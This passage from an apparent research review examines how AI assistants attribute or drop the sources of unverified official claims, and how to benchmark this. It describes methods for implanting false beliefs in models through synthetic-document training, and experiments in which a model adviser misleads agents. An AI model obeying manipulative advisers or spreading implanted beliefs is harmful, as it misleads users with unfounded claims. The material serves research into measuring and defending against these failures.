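Later systems have focused on generating credibility ratings and reordering documents. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility without human labels, then either gives the model the ratings as text or uses them to adjust how much attention the model pays to each document. It reports gains on several models and datasets. Automatic ratings need care with official claims, because any method that rewards agreement among documents would favour a press release and its ten copies over a single audit.

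Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score = similarity × source weight

The method multiplies similarity by weight, so the press release, with a similarity of 0.90 and a weight of 0.6, scores 0.54. An audit with a similarity of 0.70 and a weight of 0.9 scores 0.63 and ranks above it. On a collection of 120 health documents, the method raised the share of suitable documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The researchers assumed that data attached to a document would reveal a poor source. The method also doesn't change the model, so an assistant could read the audit first and still drop the attribution.

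*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) points out that even a system that cites perfectly needs trustworthy sources. A collection of documents chosen by the service won't cover every question, while the open web covers nearly everything but varies in quality.

Current models also differ in how they respond to a source's stated reliability. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attributed a wrong answer to a source and told models how often that source was correct. As the stated figure rose from 20% to 90%, the rate at which Gemma followed the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 58.6%. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%, and GPT-5.4's from 7.4% to 9.6%. A source that is right 90% of the time deserves some deference, so Gemma's response isn't necessarily a mistake. But a developer who adds the same reliability label to these assistants will get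 different results from each.

A wrong label could make matters worse. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the same false claim sways models far more often when it comes from an apparently credible outside source than when the user says they believe it.

### Agents with a bad adviser

Some failures happen even when a model can recognise bad information. *Under the Influence* tested this with six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as agents in 24 tasks. In each, the agent had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best of four sale listings when one was a scam, or pick the code change that fixed a security flaw. A separate model, GPT-5, had the right answer and gave advice meant either to help or to mislead.

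When the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), good advice averaged 0.54 and bad advice −0.47. Yet bad advice cut the agents' success rate by 40.6 points. The researchers suggest that training from human feedback may have made models too trusting, but they didn't test this.

They tried two remedies, a warning that the advice might be manipulative and a "vigilance harness". The harness asks the model separately which action the adviser wants, how good that action would be, and what the agent would do by itself. The model answers the last two questions without seeing the advice, so persuasive wording can't affect those answers. A formula then determines whether to follow the adviser's choice or the agent's. The table is calculated from the reported averages.

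| Remedy | Success with bad advice | Success with good advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

Without any adviser, the agents succeeded 71% of the time. The harness brings them close to that figure whether the advice is good or bad, so it mostly stops advice from mattering. The formula explains why. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and for the first piece of advice, with a rating of *v*, the update simplifies to

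new trust = 0.5 + 0.25*v*² for a positive rating, or 0.5 − 0.25*v*² for a negative one

The agent follows the advice instead of its own choice only if its trust exceeds its own expected success rate. For an agent that succeeds 70% of the time, *v* must be above 0.89. Typical good advice has a *v* of 0.54, which raises trust only to 0.57. In the shopping and code tasks, the agent makes just one decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust.

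That caution may suit an agent surrounded by scams, but an assistant that treated ministries this way would discard much of what they know. The separate questions are more useful, since an assistant could assess the evidence for a 40% cut before reading the company's description of it. But the agents could inspect the code or the listing, while for the housing target there may be no evidence beyond the official claim.

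### Learning the claim along with the label

A model trained on attributed text may learn the claim and ignore who made it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 invented documents per claim, mixed with ordinary web pages. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were famous, fictional but believable, or absent. The model believed the claims about equally in each case. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief on some tests.

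This doesn't contradict the tag experiment, because all the documents here agreed and the model had no reason to prefer one institution to another.

Labelling the documents as false weakened the model's belief only in absurd claims, such as a new law of gravity. Mayne and colleagues similarly found that models come to believe claims despite written warnings. But training the model to pretend that a claim was true prevented it from believing the claim, which suggests that a model can learn to present a position without adopting it.

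Slocum and colleagues found that once a model had absorbed a claim, it was hard to make the model doubt it. When they told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. Models usually came to believe a claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. For plausible claims, training repeatedly on a smaller set worked about as well as training on a large one. Official claims are usually plausible, and reprinted press releases repeat them. Developers who write training pairs about attribution should therefore use invented companies, or they may teach the model a real company's claims about itself.

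Developers can also use post-training to remove attribution deliberately. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as something they had learned in pretraining. In some tests this worked nearly as well as training on each fact separately, but in others it fell short, and it kept improving with more training facts. Ordinary training may accidentally have a milder version of this effect if its example answers restate retrieved documents without naming their sources.

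### Matching the method to the fault

When the model has no source for a claim, only retrieval can provide one, and only for the documents it finds. If the model recalls the 40% figure but not its source, it is best to reward the model for searching before it answers.

When the model has the source but gives it too little weight, the best-supported approach is to train it to use labels, though Pan and colleagues tested this on fake news and outdated pages, not on self-reports. Training on pairs of examples that vary the evidence could teach the same skill for official claims. Training on reasons might extend it to kinds of claims that the pairs leave out, such as a hospital's report on its own waiting times.

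Dropped attribution is the easiest fault to train against, because a grader can compare the answer with the documents and see whether "the company says" is missing. The grader should check the text the user receives, because an assistant may attribute the 40% figure in its notes but drop the attribution when it condenses the notes into a summary or turns the summary into a headline.

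## How can this behaviour be tested?

Existing tests each cover part of this behaviour. Some measure which sources a model prefers, others measure how much an interested party can change its answer, and audits mostly count the falsehoods a product repeats. A researcher needs to show an assistant the same claim from different speakers and with different evidence to find out whether it attributes claims selectively. Invented companies and ministries, like those Schuster and colleagues used, work best.

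### Eighteen versions of one claim

The claim could be that a steelworks' emissions fell by 40% last year. The researcher keeps its wording the same and varies three things around it:

- the speaker, who is the steel company, a rival company or an independent auditor
- the state of verification: a university has confirmed the fall, has found no fall, or hasn't measured anything
- the direction of interest: the claim helps the steel company or hurts it

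Interest is the hardest of these to vary, because turning a boast into an admission usually means changing the claim. Adding a sentence of background can change the speaker's interest while leaving the claim the same. Suppose a company reports that its emissions fell by 40%. In one version, it will receive a €50 million grant if they did, so the claim helps it. In the other, it is suing to overturn an emissions limit and argues that its furnaces can't run any cleaner, so the claim damages its case.

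The rival has the opposite incentives if it is competing for the grant and wants to keep the limit. The model should therefore give the company's word more weight in the lawsuit version, the rival's more weight in the grant version, and the auditor's about the same weight in both. A model that had only learned to distrust companies would not show this pattern.

Three speakers, three states of verification and two directions of interest make 18 versions of each claim. Using 200 claims about steel, hospitals and housing gives 3,600 prompts. The researcher should run each prompt several times, because Mistral's answers about the village of Volnoye changed between attempts.

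### Three separate measurements

The first measurement is the model's probability for the claim, with and without the speaker's statement. The model needs to see the background both times, because a lawsuit about dirty furnaces is itself a reason to doubt that emissions fell. The two answers give the likelihood ratio that the model has in effect used:

implied likelihood ratio = odds after the statement / odds before it

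A model that raises its probability for a claim from 50% to 80% after reading a company's statement has multiplied the odds by 4, and so has one that goes from 20% to 50%. There is no correct multiplier for a statement by an invented company, but an admission should raise the odds by a larger factor than a boast. The researcher can add a track record to set a numerical target. If outsiders checked 20 similar announcements by the company and confirmed 12, a probability near 60% is reasonable and 95% isn't.

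Next, the researcher starts a new conversation, asks an ordinary question such as "Did the steelworks cut its emissions last year?", and records whether the model names the source in its answer. The conversation has to be new because a request for a probability would hint to the model that the claim is doubtful.

The last test measures whether the model keeps attributions when it rewrites a text. The model receives a text that attributes a claim with "the company says" and has to summarise it, write a headline for it or translate it. Keeping the source doesn't have to make a headline longer, since "Company reports 40% emissions cut" has as many words as "Company cuts emissions by 40%". If each rewrite kept 80% of attributions, only about half would remain after three successive rewrites (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

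Translation may do less damage than summarising. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) compared 120 Russian and Spanish paragraphs with their translations and found that the translations kept 80 to 100% of evidential wording, which shows how a writer knows something. But it studied ten features of language, not official claims. Turkish needs its own scoring rule, because the ending *-mIş* can mark a claim as hearsay without showing whose claim it is.

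### Two models and a misleading score

Suppose a test has 100 unverified self-reports, which an assistant should attribute, and 100 verified facts, which it should state plainly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified self-reports attributed | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Verified facts attributed | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| First rate minus second | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Items handled correctly | 110 of 200 | 160 of 200 |

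Model A attributes more of the self-reports to their source, so it scores higher if the researcher counts only those. But it attributes nearly every claim, including verified ones, so a reader learns almost nothing from its use of "the company says". With samples this small, its score of 0.10 is barely distinguishable from zero.

Total accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of items. Model B gets 80% right here and model A gets 55%, but model A would score higher if self-reports made up more than about 78% of the test, even if neither model changed. Different pairs of rates can give the same difference. A model that attributed 60 self-reports and no verified facts would also score 0.60, so it is best to publish both rates.

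The verified facts in the test should include official claims that outsiders have confirmed. If they were all facts like the boiling point of water, a model could score well by attributing every sentence that mentions a company to that company.

### FactBank's labels

A grader needs a rule for deciding whether an answer has vouched for a claim. The labels in *FactBank* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2009), a collection of news articles, suit this purpose. They record how certain each event is according to each source in the text, including the writer.

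An event can be certain (CT), probable (PR) or possible (PS), with a plus sign if the source presents it as real and a minus sign if the source denies it. If the source doesn't know or doesn't commit itself, the event is labelled Uu. A rarer label, CTu, covers cases like "The ministry knows whether emissions fell", where the source is certain but the reader doesn't learn the answer.

An event in a single sentence can have several labels, one for each source. In an example from *From structure to interpretation* (Saurí and Pustejovsky, 2008), the Russian newspaper Izvestiya said that leaders of the G7 countries were pretending that all was well with Russia's economy. The leaders present this as certainly true (CT+), Izvestiya presents it as certainly false (CT−), and the writer doesn't commit either way (Uu). The scheme also keeps the whole chain of sources, because the reader has only the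 writer's word for what Izvestiya said. An assistant that cites a newspaper that cites a ministry creates a similar chain.

The annotators used tests rather than their impressions. To decide whether the label Uu applied, they asked whether the text could go on to either confirm or deny the event, as it can after "The company said its emissions fell". Agreement between two annotators was 0.82, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

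The labels can score an assistant if the grader treats the assistant as the writer:

| Answer | Label for the company | Label for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| "The company cut its emissions by 40%." | None | CT+ |
| "The company says it cut its emissions by 40%." | CT+ | Uu |
| "It probably did. The company says it cut its emissions by 40%, but I found no outside measurement." | CT+ | PR+ |
| "It didn't. The company says it cut its emissions by 40%, but a university found no fall." | CT+ | CT− |

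When a company's boast is unchecked but more likely true than false, the best labels are CT+ for the company and PR+ for the assistant. Using Uu for the assistant would attribute the claim to the company but omit the assistant's judgement of how likely it is. If a sound audit confirms the claim, the assistant's label should be CT+. FactBank can't supply these target labels because it records what a text commits each source to, not what the evidence supports. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) adapts FactBank's values to politicians' statements.

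Language models have done badly at assigning the labels themselves. *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025) tested models such as GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-R1. On a scale from 0 to 100, the best score was 78.9 for the writer's view of events but only 25.3 for the views of quoted sources. The most common error was naming the wrong source, often the writer instead of the person quoted. Almost half of the errors came from missing events or marking too many, which can't happen when the grader already knows which claim to look for, so the 25.3 exaggerates the problem for a test of attribution.

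### What recent benchmarks measure

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, came closest to measuring dropped attribution in ordinary use. They gave up to 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites uploaded documents. Of 40 answers, 12 contained something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM.

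The tools rarely invented names or numbers. More often they added their own interpretation or turned an attributed opinion into a plain statement, which the researchers call *attribution drift*. For example, one tool presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Most of the errors fitted only under "miscellaneous" in the standard list of error types the researchers used. One person marked all 40 answers, so the percentages are rough.

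Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often a rewritten sentence sounds more or less certain than the original. They counted "may", "suggests" and "according to" among the signals of certainty. When five models paraphrased scientific findings, 38 to 64% of the paraphrases differed in certainty from the originals, and 44 to 75% of the versions differed when the models rewrote the findings as news. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Human-written news versions of the same findings differed 24% of the time, though their writers had other goals and more context.

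Repeated rewriting had different effects on different texts. With radiology reports, Claude Haiku 4.5 raised certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A researcher therefore has to run the whole chain, because the total loss can't be calculated from a single step as it was in the 0.8³ example.

An instruction to preserve certainty made increases in certainty about as common as decreases, but around 40% of the rewritten sentences still differed in certainty from the originals. A test that reported only the average shift would have made the problem look solved.

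Other benchmarks check citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) examined reports by 14 models. For 12 of the models, over 94% of links worked. But the share of statements that the linked page supported ranged from 24% to 77%. An assistant can score well on both measures without saying who made a claim, as it can on the citation check by Vykopal and colleagues.

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) scored four models' answers to 3,135 political questions on sources, factual accuracy and neutrality. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in 91% of its answers, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude's sources scored higher (81.5 against 74.3 out of 100). Source quality and accuracy evidently need separate scores. None of these benchmarks tests whether an assistant attributes unverified self-reports while stating verified ones plainly.

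### Who decides that a claim is verified?

A researcher who invents the claims and writes the documents also decides whether the evidence supports each claim. Even experts disagree about this when the claims are real. Wilde and colleagues had specialists with fact-checking experience judge whether evidence supported each claim, and the specialists' agreement was only 0.39, where 1 is perfect. Most of the disagreement was about how strictly to apply the standard, such as how many countries count as "most states".

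The raters' rule for doubtful cases would also be unsuitable for testing attribution. Raters marked a claim false only if evidence clearly contradicted it, and otherwise marked it true. That is reasonable for catching false statements. But if a ministry says it met its housing target and nobody has checked, raters following this rule would mark the ministry's claim true, and would also mark true an assistant's plain statement that the ministry met the target.

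A test of attribution needs a third label, "unverified", and raters would probably agree more if they answered narrower questions. For a ministry's count of houses, they could be asked whether anyone outside the ministry counted the houses, whose records the outsiders used, and who paid them. If the researcher publishes the raters' answers, a critic who defines independent verification differently can rescore the test.

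### Claims whose status changes

A claim that is unverified when a researcher writes the test may be verified later. If an auditor confirms the 40% figure a month afterwards, an assistant with web search will find the audit and correctly drop "the company says". A grader using the old answer key would mark that as a mistake.

One solution is to supply all the documents and switch off search, which keeps the test stable but doesn't test how well the assistant searches. The other is to test with live search and record the date of every question and answer. Wilde and colleagues gave their raters the date of each answer so they could judge it on the evidence available at the time, and they replace about 500 questions a month. Researchers who do this should keep the expired questions, because a good assistant's answer should change when an audit appears.

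In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days with 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories in six languages, usually within a day of publication. The best chatbots scored over 90%, but lost 11 to 13% when they had to answer in their own words. Tests of attribution need free answers, because a multiple-choice option already contains the wording being tested.

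The answer key for same-day questions can also include official claims. One question asked how many detainees had been transferred from Syria to Iraq, a figure that the BBC's story attributed to a spokesman. A chatbot that picked that figure was marked correct, whether or not the spokesman was right.

### Swapping governments and parties

To test for political bias, a researcher can give an assistant the same press release twice, once as coming from a left-wing government and once from a right-wing one. The researcher then counts the pairs in which the assistant attributes the claims to one government but states them as fact for the other. If 200 pairs produce 40 of these, an even-handed assistant should split them roughly 20 to 20. A split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about 0.2% of the time.

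Real governments have different track records, so the researcher could run the pairs again with the same record written into both versions. If the gap disappears, the assistant was probably relying on what it had learned about the two governments. A gap that remains is harder to defend.

Wilde and colleagues measured political lean without matched pairs. When GPT-5.5's answers failed their neutrality test, they leaned left 15.5 times as often as right, while Grok 4.3's failed answers leaned right 4.2 times as often as left. These ratios don't show whether a model applies different standards of evidence to each side's claims. They also cover only American politics, so they can't show whether a model accepts Western ministries' claims more readily than those of other ministries.

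### Graders with the same fault

Researchers use AI models to grade thousands of answers because people can't mark that many, but the graders may have the fault being tested for. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, models judged claims about invented people. The small model phi4 accepted 21% of the false claims after one news report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% after a single report. Either model would be a poor judge of whether anyone had verified a ministry's announcement.

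A grader can also count a false claim as an error when the model is only attributing it to a source. Rodrigues (2026) withdrew his own result for this reason in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*. Teams of three AI agents planned trips, with wrong details inserted into some agents' instructions. When every agent saw the others' messages, the error rate seemed to rise from 0.29 to 0.55. But the grader flagged any mention of a wrong value, even in a sentence like "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona".

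Rodrigues had three models from different companies relabel the outputs, separating errors that an agent asserted from errors that it attributed to someone else. The increase was 0.20 when both kinds were counted, but the difference was −0.02 for assertions alone, too small to distinguish from zero. This suggests that adding graders doesn't help if they all answer the wrong question, though the new labels also come from AI and human checks are still pending.

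*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compares eight AI graders with labels from a council of six AI judges. If all six judges share a mistake, a grader that also makes it will look correct. Belem and colleagues did better by comparing their grader with 129 people. The grader matched the consensus more closely than the average person did, although the people often disagreed with each other.

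The simplest safeguard is to plant answers with known labels among the real ones. News stories with marked sources, like the 34 articles and 557 sourced statements in *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (2025), could provide some. Planted answers also let the researcher correct the results. Suppose the grader misses 10% of attributions and sees one in 5% of answers that have none. Then

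true rate = (measured rate − 0.05) / 0.85

Model B's rates of 70% and 10% would appear as 64.5% and 13.5%, and its difference of 0.60 would shrink to 0.51.

### Models that need a reminder

A model may attribute claims well only when the prompt mentions sources. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims after one report and 76% after three copies of it. When a note explained that all three copies came from one source, it accepted none. Discounting the extra copies should only have returned acceptance to 64%, so the note seems to have worked partly as a warning.

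Part of that drop came from the answer format, which allowed only "true" or "false". When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them with the note. "Unsure" is a reasonable answer to an unverified claim, and a test that doesn't offer it will make a cautious model look like one that disbelieves everything.

The researcher can measure dependence on reminders by running every item with two prompts. One asks for a summary that takes care over the reliability of sources. The other asks for an ordinary task, such as a one-page briefing on the steel industry in which the 40% claim is one of ten facts. If a model attributes the claim in 85% of the careful summaries but only 40% of the briefings, it can recognise a self-report but often omits the attribution without a reminder. The rate in the briefings better predicts what most users will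 get, because few of them will ask about sources.
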